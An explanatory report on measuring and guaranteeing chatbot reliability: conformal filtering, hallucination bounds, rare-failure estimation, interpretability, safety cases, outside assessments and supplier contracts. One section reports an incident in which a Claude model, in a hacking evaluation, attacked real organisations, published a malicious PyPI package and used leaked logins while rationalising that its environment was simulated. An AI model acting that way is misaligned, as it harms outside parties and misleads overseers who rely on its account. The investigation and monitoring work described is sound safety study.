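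The method deletes more text when its scores are bad. The researchers tested it on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three collections, and marked all the claims themselves. For short biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, but the method deleted around half of all claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the method deleted about a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, the share rose by a similar amount, and the method deleted only about 10% of the claims.

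In a biography of a Canadian journalist, the method removed his date and place of birth and a list of award nominations but kept the account of his career. It removed everything from a biography of a high jumper, leaving an empty answer that counts as correct under the guarantee, and the user received a suggestion to try a search engine.

It also doesn't account for harm caused by the deletions. If the software deletes "no more than four doses in 24 hours" and keeps "give 5 ml when the fever returns", every remaining claim is correct, but the answer is more dangerous.

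### Right on average

The probability in the guarantee is an average over questions. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 questions are about common medicines and 100 are about rare ones. If 95% of the filtered answers about common medicines are free of errors but only 45% of those about rare medicines are, the overall figure is 90%. A 90% guarantee would therefore hold, even though a parent who asks about a rare medicine gets much less protection.

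The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration questions. A supplier normally uses one set, which may give a threshold that is too low. When Mohri and Hashimoto redrew their small calibration sets, the measured share of correct answers varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

Later methods address the first problem by setting a target for each group. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), Cherian and colleagues extended the guarantee to subgroups of prompts in 2024. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) proves a version that holds within each group. The supplier has to define the groups beforehand and find enough calibration questions for each. No such method gives a guarantee for an individual parent, because a group of one provides no calibration data.

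*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) provides a different guarantee, that a set of answers contains at least one correct answer with a chosen probability. This could help a pharmacist who checks the options, but a parent who reads "5 ml or 10 ml" still doesn't know which dose to give.

All these guarantees depend on who or what decides whether a claim is correct. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) separates the score that ranks claims from the function that compares them with a reference, and notes that a language model can do the comparison. If one does, the guarantee covers the claims that the model labels correct, including any that are false.

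### A stress test

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the method on models that receive a reference text along with the question, as the pharmacy's chatbot could receive the leaflet. They found that high targets often led to empty or uninformative answers, so they also measured how often any claim survived and whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question.

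Replacing 10%, 25% or 50% of the correct claims with plausible false ones sharply reduced the share of fully correct answers, to below the target, because the calibration data contained no such false claims. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty.

Small models that check whether a reference text supports a claim did at least as well as large language models at scoring claims, using less than a hundredth of the computation. For a pharmacy with a reliable leaflet, comparing each claim with the leaflet is therefore a sensible first choice.

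### Why some errors are expected

Better filtering can't change what the model learned in training. A mathematical argument also shows that some models must make errors. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) consider arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as a village pharmacy's opening hours on a particular public holiday.

The argument uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that the next bird will belong to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data estimates how often new text will state a fact missing from that data.

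Initial training rewards a model for predicting text well, which tends to make it calibrated. Here this means that the statements it generates with probability z also make up, on average, a share z of real text. Such a model has to give some probability to facts it hasn't seen. It cannot tell these facts from the far more numerous false statements that look just like them, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods. With 99% probability over training sets, and under some regularity conditions,

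hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300F ÷ H − 7 ÷ √n

M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, n. F is the number of facts of this kind, and H is the number of possible false statements of the same kind. Suppose M is 20%, miscalibration is 1%, n is one million, and H is so large that F ÷ H is negligible. The model then hallucinates in at least 0.20 − 0.01 − 0.007 = 18.3% of its statements of this kind.

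Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that respond to prompts and may answer "I don't know". They compared writing with the easier task of judging whether given statements are valid, when half are valid and half are errors. A model's error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate in judging, apart from small corrections. For example, if a model can only guess which birthdays are right, it misjudges about half of them, so almost all the statements it writes about them are wrong.

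### The way out through abstaining

The theorem allows for systems that never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers from a fixed database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". This program isn't calibrated, because it doesn't match how often statements appear in real text, but a pharmacy's chatbot doesn't need to do that. The lower bound applies to base models, which have had only the initial training, and later training can make a model less calibrated and more careful.

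"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that standard tests discourage models from admitting they don't know an answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks it reviews, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives only partial credit. On those nine, a model that guesses with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than one that admits it doesn't know.

Their proposal is to state a confidence target t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. For a model that is right with probability p, the expected score of answering is

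p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The model's average score is positive only if its probability of being right, p, is greater than the target, t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, so it should abstain, while one that is 95% sure would score 0.5.

A chatbot that refuses every question makes no errors, so a supplier that reports an error rate should also report how many questions the chatbot answers. In the earlier experiment, the probe that replaced risky answers with "I don't know" also replaced about half of the correct ones.

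### What the theorem covers

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that a model can't avoid hallucinating just by giving up calibration if it still makes statements that were not in its training data. If at most one in 1,000 of the unseen statements can be true, their theorem implies that, with 95% probability, at least 98% of what the model says outside its training data is false, however large that data is.

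This assumes that all unseen statements look equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for statements that follow from a rule. A chatbot can use the syrup's dose to work out correctly how long a bottle lasts, even if no training text gave the answer. Das and Srivastava's experiments also used very simple programs that pick each word based on the few words before it, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The experiments suggest that feedback on a model's outputs may reduce hallucination even if the model keeps producing new statements.

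A supplier can't use the theorem to excuse a wrong dose of a common medicine. The correct dose appears in many texts, and Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts that appear more than once. If the chatbot says 10 ml, something else caused the error, perhaps mistakes in the training data or a model that fits the data poorly. The supplier can also give the model the leaflet so that it doesn't have to rely on memory. Kalai and colleagues caution that a model that searches for sources may still guess when the search finds nothing useful.

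The result also sets only a minimum for errors, so a pharmacy that wants to know the most errors it should expect still has to test the model.

### Every change needs a new test

A measured limit applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Suppose the chatbot passes 3,000 tests, and the supplier then uses a knowledge edit to correct a dose. If the edit also makes the chatbot give the wrong dose for the sugar-free syrup, and one question in 200 is about that product, the failure rate rises to at least 0.5%, five times the old limit of 0.1%. The 3,000 tests don't rule this out, because they were run on the weights from before the edit.

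A statistical limit on the error rate no longer applies after a new steering vector, a model update or a change to the written instructions. Only a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model still applies, such as a proof about software that copies a dose from a table.

Chen and colleagues' experiments show how a conformal guarantee can fail in this way. They set thresholds using claims that GPT-4 had written, then applied them to the answers of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially at high targets and on mathematics problems. Some scoring methods still seemed to meet the target, but they deleted many more correct claims and behaved differently with other models. The problem didn't arise when the thresholds came from the same model's answers.

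*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) found similar differences for rare failures. Its estimates of how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing resources varied substantially between models and between sets of prompts.

The supplier needs fresh questions for the new test if it used the old ones to design the change. It should also count every version it tries. Suppose it makes 20 steering vectors, and the chatbot's true failure rate with each is 1 in 1,000 questions. Each version has a 5% chance of answering 3,000 test questions without a failure, so if the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version does. Reporting only that version would make the chatbot look safer than it is.

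Ulurmak and Kurban call for "version-locked evaluation", in which each result applies to one fixed version of a model. A pharmacy could ask the supplier to name the version in its reports and give notice before changing it.

### Failures too rare to sample

Access to a model's internals can make these statistical methods more efficient. For example, a probe could supply the scores for conformal filtering. The guarantee would hold even if the probe were inaccurate, but a more accurate probe would let the filter keep more of the correct claims.

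Internal access can also help to estimate failures that would almost never appear in an ordinary test. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws answers from a version of the model that fails more often and then corrects for the difference. They make the unsafe version with a steering vector. The estimate from k sampled answers is

(1 ÷ k) Σ [p(x) ÷ q(x)] × h(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the original model writes answer x, q(x) is the probability that the steered one does, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the steered one does so once in ten. In 500 answers from the steered model, about 50 are harmful. If each of these is 1,000 times less likely in the original, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, which is 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably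 have found nothing.

In tests on harmful requests, sycophancy and hallucination, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. However, it gives an estimate rather than an upper limit. If the original model sometimes fails in a way that the steered one almost never does, the sample will probably miss that failure and the estimate will be too low. The method also relies on a language model to judge the answers.

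Angell and colleagues then used the risks of individual questions to forecast the worst case among new ones. If F is the share of questions whose risk is at or below some level, the chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds that level is

1 − Fⁿ

If one question in 10,000 reaches a given level of risk, there is an 86% chance that 20,000 questions will include at least one. The forecasts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) were accurate when the researchers split one set of questions at random into a test part and a deployment part, but real users may ask different questions from those in the test. The paper suggests updating the forecasts during deployment, which would make them less vulnerable to that shift.

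In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied rare failures across many inputs. In small transformers, they compared importance sampling, which here means searching for inputs that lead to the rare output, with extrapolating from the model's activations. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

One extrapolation method splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 1,000 activations yield a million combinations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that this can bias the estimate because the method treats the two parts as independent when they may only be uncorrelated. Some combinations may then be much rarer in the real model than in the calculation.

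A full explanation of a failure could save far more computation. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes an output that occurs only if three independent conditions are all true. If each is true about once in a million cases, finding the output by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ attempts. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately and multiply the results, which takes about 3 million samples. An insurer could use such an estimate to price a rare but very expensive failure, provided the conditions really are independent.

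The center has since tested this approach on randomly generated networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that uses about as much computation as N samples and sometimes estimates probabilities 100 times lower than 1 ÷ N with an error of less than 30%. Those networks were untrained, so they lack the structure that a language model learns. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the center still needs estimators that work on a wide range of networks and tools that identify structure as training adds it to the weights.

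## How developers and outside assessors use internal evidence

Bengio and colleagues found that robust, quantified assurances are missing for general-purpose models, so developers rely on a mixture of weaker evidence when deciding whether to release them. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing their models' risks in 2025, but most such efforts are voluntary.

In principle, internal evidence could improve these decisions by revealing what tests miss. After an accident, it could also show what caused the error, which would make liability easier to assign.

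### Two laboratories change their aims

The field's older aim was to reverse-engineer models, as an engineer might work out how a program runs without its source code. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the home page for its interpretability research, still starts from the observation that nobody really knows how language models work internally, and states the team's aim of changing this.

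Around the start of December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up its ambition to reverse-engineer models for a more practical one. The team now picks problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. It starts with the simplest methods, such as written instructions, steering, probes or reading the model's reasoning, and develops something more complex only if they fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises them to set a time limit and then check their findings on a proxy task.

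A team working this way on the pharmacy's chatbot might measure its progress by counting wrong doses on 500 test questions. It would try a better instruction first, then a probe, and would train a sparse autoencoder only if neither was good enough.

The DeepMind interpretability team turned to pragmatic interpretability partly because ordinary probes had beaten its detectors built from sparse autoencoders. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) also cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognised tests, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods. Nanda, who leads the team, had already said in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Wiblin that he no longer saw a realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give robust guarantees. The podcast's summary suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, which would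 miss a concept almost one time in five, would still be useful alongside other techniques.

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic updated its own priorities in a similar direction, favouring monitoring and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour over full understanding. Researchers can check their results on both tasks. They can see whether a monitor catches a known problem, and they can test a suspected cause by removing it, or by looking for it in the training data, as Anthropic did when Claude answered English questions in Russian.

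### The case for full understanding

A proxy task works only if researchers already know the right answer. If a tool finds a secret that they trained a model to hide, they learn that the tool can find secrets of that kind. They cannot build proxy tasks for failures nobody has thought of, which are the failures a guarantee most needs to cover. If models recognise when they are being tested, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence, and a thorough account of the model's computation would be more useful.

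Proofs are a second reason to keep the older aim of understanding how models compute their answers. The short proofs about small transformers depended on knowing how the model computed its answer, and a probe that performs well on a benchmark does not provide that knowledge.

Critics of the pragmatic approach also worry that it will narrow research. Interpretability methods take a lot of resources, and if researchers must always compare them with less demanding methods that ignore the model's internals, they may keep whatever improves the score and drop work that would have led to understanding. Such understanding might have uses that nobody can list in advance, as Newton's mechanics and Darwin's theory of evolution did.

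These arguments show that full understanding would be valuable, but not that anyone can achieve it soon. Experts had to revise their explanation of even tiny networks twice. The DeepMind team argues that more people should work pragmatically, not that everyone should. A few groups could keep pursuing full understanding while a supplier that has to release a chatbot this year uses the methods that work now.

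### Why Claude attacked real systems

An investigation at Anthropic shows what internal evidence can add after a model has done harm. At the end of July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. These tests require a model to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but because of a configuration error, they did.

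Anthropic first attributed the attacks to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the internet they could reach was simulated. By the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) examined whether the models believed what they had written. It added a fourth incident, which staff found while collecting records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

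In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. To register, it had looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number and eventually found an email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

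The investigators read the model's reasoning, interrupted copies of the transcript with questions, and edited the transcript to see whether the model would act differently. None of this required access to activations, and it produced the clearest results:

- Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions.
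- When the investigators added signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of runs either way.
- A direct statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.
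- A reminder to attack only the named targets stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that the company should not have relied on the model's own account in July.

### What the activations added

The investigators also searched Mythos 5's activations for signs of unstated doubt about its outputs. They used natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English, and a template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

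Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions suggested the environment was real. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the description referred to a real Stripe checkout page. With the template lens, words such as "perhaps" scored high at 11.6% of token positions in sentences describing the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

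This is weak evidence of hidden doubt. The rate of high scores in the comparison text would account for about 70% of the template lens's high scores. The strength of the autoencoder's evidence depends on how often it produces such descriptions for a model that has no doubts. If it did so 15% of the time, 35 of the 44 cases would be false alarms.

The investigators also examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. They found repeated signs of rationalisation in 103 (4%), with descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". An answer counted only if at least ten tokens had such signs in at least three of five sets of descriptions. However, the descriptions may have only summarised the text, since the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated.

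The investigators ran the same test on a second model, which was an internal research model. In 210 answers, the model wrote that it would not attack a real target but then carried on with its task. Ten of these answers contained the same signs. For comparison, the investigators examined answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, and they found no reliable sign there. The difference suggests rationalisation, but ten cases are too few to show how often it happens.

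Anthropic described the internal readings from Mythos 5 as inconclusive on their own, but as weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. The company put more trust in the model's written reasoning and answers to questions because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

### What the investigation left open

The investigators could not establish whether Mythos 5 knew that it was attacking real systems. They also searched for a cause in the training of models since Claude 4 and did not find a single one. Some training transcripts contained biased reasoning, but it did not become more common during training, and adding more training environments designed to improve the models' behaviour reduced it.

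In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. However, the newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true, so the results may not carry over to real systems.

One finding from the Mythos 5 incident favours internal monitoring. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Activations would give a monitor evidence besides the text, although the activation readings in this case were too uncertain to serve as an alarm.

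Anthropic responded by improving its monitoring, securing its test environments, setting requirements for outside testers and adding tests for this behaviour. The transcripts alone would have justified each change. The company believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

METR has an agreement to investigate the four incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined these runs and appeared in October alongside an independent report.

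### Safety cases

Developers can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular context. The practice comes from older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged AI companies to write and share safety cases, and suggested that governments might use them to check whether companies comply with future rules.

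A safety case starts with one main claim, divides it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For the pharmacy, the main claim might be that the chatbot is acceptably safe for answering questions about children's medicines. It could depend on three others:

1. Every dose on the screen matches the leaflet. The supplier has checked the whole table.
2. The chatbot sends urgent cases to a doctor. It has passed 3,000 tests.
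3. Staff notice and correct other errors. A probe flags doubtful answers for a pharmacist.

If the main claim needs all three to be true, the chance that it fails is at most the sum of their chances of failing:

P(at least one claim is false) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃

Suppose the supplier puts its doubts about the three claims at 1%, 5% and 10%, for a total of 16%. A perfect proof of the first claim would reduce the total only to 15%, because most of the doubt concerns the other two.

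Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, bases its argument about misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended) on eight claims, none of which is about interpretability. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and another is that the company's safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known problems. To argue that the models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, the company draws on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause problems, how it trained these models, and an assessment of their behaviour and alignment.

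The conclusions are judgements such as "very unlikely", not measured failure rates. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, notes that Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" and that it overlooked a gap in one of its classifiers for eleven months, a kind of failure that studying the model's activations would not have revealed.

No published safety case appears to rely on interpretability alone. Current tools cannot establish that a danger is absent, but they can add to the evidence for one of the smaller claims, as the probe does in the pharmacy's case.

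### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Developers have an interest in the conclusions of their own safety arguments, so outsiders' access to the evidence matters. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted version and other material from the company (METR, 2026).

Its October review of the August *Risk Report* had a narrower basis. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after its comments and kept their conclusions. Reviewers with this access can judge whether an argument follows from its evidence, but they cannot repeat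 a test or search for behaviour that the company missed.

METR had much more access when it reviewed the same report's section on automated research, which concerns AI systems that speed up AI development. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

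Anthropic could redact any unpublished information from this review, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. Such disclosure lets readers distinguish conclusions supported by published evidence from those they have to take on trust.

### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

An embedded assessor works inside a developer, with access to its staff, documents and internal systems. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that this access lets assessors study in more depth the risks that depend on how a company uses its models internally. In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies committed to such assessments, and on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

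| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | Use interpretability to monitor and debug training runs | Model internals |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
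| Transluce | Examine how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests |

The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI cannot ask Apollo for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the agreement.

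Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff who take part. OpenAI decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will report which ones OpenAI refuses. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public would not read about a serious problem it found in one of them, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would.

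Goodfire is the only one of the four whose assessment centres on interpretability. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders less of an independent check than an assessment written mainly for them would.

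Others object to the programme as a whole. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the employee-like access the company promised. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. GovAI recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, whereas two of these pilots last six weeks and four months.

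Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims made by the developer. Readers can then hold the developer to those claims. Apollo's pilot covers four such claims, including that training did not encourage models to undermine control and that any reasoning behind an attempt to do so would be detectable. Apollo has only just begun its assessment and Transluce's access starts in early December, so neither has conclusions to report yet.

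The first assessments cover models during training and internal use. Even if every finding became public, a pharmacy would learn little from them about how often its chatbot gives the wrong dose.

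## What suppliers promise in their contracts

When a model's mistake costs a customer money, the contract usually determines how much of the loss the customer can recover from the supplier. A warranty is a contractual promise that a product has a stated quality, with a remedy if it does not. An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's losses from specified claims. A liability cap is the most one party can owe the other under the contract.

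### A contract for an interpretability tool

Goodfire, which used probes to train Gemma, also sells the Silico platform. Customers upload their own models to Silico to understand, test, steer, adapt and monitor them. The *Silico Terms of Use* show what one seller of such tools will promise about the results.

Suppose the company that supplies the pharmacy's chatbot uses Silico to correct the dose the chatbot gives for the fever syrup and to build a probe for wrong doses. The chatbot company is Goodfire's customer, and the pharmacy is the chatbot company's customer.

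Goodfire provides its platform and services "as is", so the customer accepts any faults. It disclaims every warranty, including those the law might otherwise imply, such as fitness for a particular purpose. It also does not promise that the platform, or anything produced by using it, will be accurate or "achieve any intended result". The edited chatbot is produced by using Silico, so the disclaimer covers the chatbot's answers as well as Silico's reports. The chatbot company has no warranty to rely on if the edit fails or if Silico gives a feature a misleading label.

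### Professional and workmanlike services

Goodfire promises to perform its services, which include technical support, research and help from its engineers, "in a professional and workmanlike manner". This promise covers how Goodfire's staff work, not how the model performs afterwards. Goodfire would probably breach it if an engineer edited the wrong version of the model by mistake, but probably not if the engineer followed good practice and the chatbot still kept giving wrong doses.

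Good practice is hard to define in such a young field. Since older tests overstated how well edits work, a customer could argue that a professional would now check the model's free-form answers before calling an edit successful. Goodfire could reply that no accepted standard requires this.

The promise also seems to conflict with the disclaimer, which covers services and rejects both express and implied warranties. The customer might argue that the promise is a duty about how Goodfire does the work, not a warranty, or that specific wording should prevail over general wording. Even if the customer is right, the terms set out no particular remedy, such as redoing the work for free. The customer can end the agreement if Goodfire commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it within 30 days of receiving notice, but ending it doesn't entitle the customer to a refund. The customer would have to claim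 damages, which other clauses limit.

### What the order form can change

Each customer also has an order form, which sets the fees and the length of the contract. If the order form conflicts with Goodfire's standard terms, the order form prevails on the matters it covers. A customer with enough bargaining power can therefore negotiate a promise of accuracy, a wider indemnity or a higher cap on liability.

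Anything the customer wants to rely on has to be in these documents, because the agreement replaces all earlier written or oral representations. For example, Goodfire's researchers reduced Gemma's hallucinations by 58% in an experiment, but a customer that bought Silico because of this result would have no contractual promise of a similar reduction unless the order form included one.

Unless the order form provides otherwise, Goodfire offers trial customers no warranties, indemnities or support commitments, and they use the trial features at their own risk.

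### An indemnity for intellectual property

Goodfire indemnifies paying customers against claims that the platform infringes someone's US intellectual property rights. If a rival company sued the chatbot company because Silico used a patented method, Goodfire would take over the defence and pay the losses. The indemnity does not apply if the infringement arises from the customer's own model or data. It also doesn't cover injuries, so the chatbot company would have to defend itself if a family sued over a wrong dose.

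In return, the customer gives Goodfire a broader indemnity, covering third-party claims based on the customer's negligence or on use of the platform that the agreement does not authorise. Suppose the family sues both companies because nobody tested the edited chatbot properly. If testing was the chatbot company's job, it might have to pay Goodfire's losses and legal fees as well as its own. The customer's obligation has no cap, because the clauses that limit liability protect only Goodfire.

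### Excluded losses and the cap

Goodfire excludes liability for several kinds of loss, including lost profits, lost revenue, damage to reputation, lost data and the cost of a replacement service. This applies however the loss arises and even if Goodfire could have foreseen it. It also excludes "consequential" and "indirect" losses, which are roughly those that result from the customer's particular circumstances rather than directly from the breach. Lawyers often argue about which losses these words cover.

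For any loss that remains, the cap is the total that the customer paid Goodfire in the twelve months before the event that led to the claim. If Goodfire is legally liable, the most the customer can recover is therefore

recovery = the smaller of (losses that are not excluded) and (fees paid in the previous twelve months)

If Goodfire is not liable, the recovery is zero.

The cap depends on how much the customer has already paid. If a customer owes $200,000 a year in four equal instalments and something goes wrong after only the first payment, in the first quarter, its cap is $50,000. During a free trial the cap would be zero. The cap also applies to all claims added together, so a customer with three separate claims cannot recover a year's fees for each.

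Many contracts exempt some obligations, such as the indemnity for intellectual property, from the cap. Goodfire's clause has no such exemption. Read literally, it would limit even the patent claim in the earlier example to a year's fees.

### A claim for $3 million

Suppose the chatbot company has paid Goodfire $200,000 over the past year and uses Silico to edit its model. The edited chatbot tells parents to give too much fever syrup, several families are harmed, and the company has to pay them $3 million.

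The company must first show that Goodfire broke a duty. A wrong answer is not enough, since Goodfire never promised right ones. If Goodfire's engineers worked competently, the company may recover nothing. If they were careless, Goodfire could argue that payments to the families are an indirect loss and therefore excluded. If that argument fails, the cap still applies, and the chatbot company is left with at least

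$3,000,000 − $200,000 = $2,800,000

The table shows how the result depends on the facts and on the order form. In the last two rows, the order form treats payments to injured people as a direct loss and raises the cap to $1 million.

| Situation | Goodfire pays | Insurer pays | Chatbot company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire broke no duty | $0 | $0 | $3,000,000 |
| Breach, but the loss counts as indirect | $0 | $0 | $3,000,000 |
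| Breach, and the loss counts as direct | $200,000 | $0 | $2,800,000 |
| Breach, with the negotiated order form | $1,000,000 | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| The same, with insurance that pays all but the first $50,000 of the rest | $1,000,000 | $1,950,000 | $50,000 |

These figures leave out the chatbot company's own lost sales, which the standard terms exclude in every case.

The families might instead sue the pharmacy, which has its own contract with the chatbot company. If that contract caps liability at one year's fees, $50,000, the pharmacy could recover only that much of the $3 million from the chatbot company, which would then have little to claim from Goodfire. When every contract in a chain has a cap, most of a large loss stays with whichever company the injured people sue. Some legal rules can void such caps.

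### When the tool is switched off

A customer may rely on Silico for continuous monitoring as well as for a single edit. Goodfire does not promise that the platform will run without interruption, and it can suspend access if it reasonably decides that the customer's use creates a security, legal or operational risk. Parents could still ask the pharmacy's chatbot about doses while the probe was unavailable, so the chatbot company would need another safeguard for that period.

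When the contract ends, the customer has to delete or return all of Goodfire's intellectual property, which is defined to include the probes, diagnostics and reports that Goodfire provides with the platform. The customer owns the data generated through its own use of Silico, including analyses and evaluation results. This distinction could matter after an accident, when the chatbot company may need to prove how it tested the edit. A careful customer would have the order form state which probes and reports it can keep.

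### How Goodfire's terms have changed

Goodfire's *Terms of Use* (2024) cover its website and allow only personal, non-commercial use, so they differ from the Silico terms partly because the website is free and Silico is a paid product.

| | Website terms, 2024 | Silico terms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of results | No warranty, and users rely on outputs at their own risk | No warranty |
| Quality of work | Goodfire "strives" to improve accuracy and reliability | Professional and workmanlike services |
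| Indemnity from Goodfire | None | US intellectual property claims against the platform |
| Liability for direct losses | None | Up to twelve months' fees |
| Stated exception for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Yes | No |

Goodfire gives paying customers an indemnity and some money if it is at fault, but it still doesn't promise that the results will be right. The newer Silico terms are stricter on customers in one respect, because their limit on liability has no exception for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Goodfire accepted such an exception in 2024.

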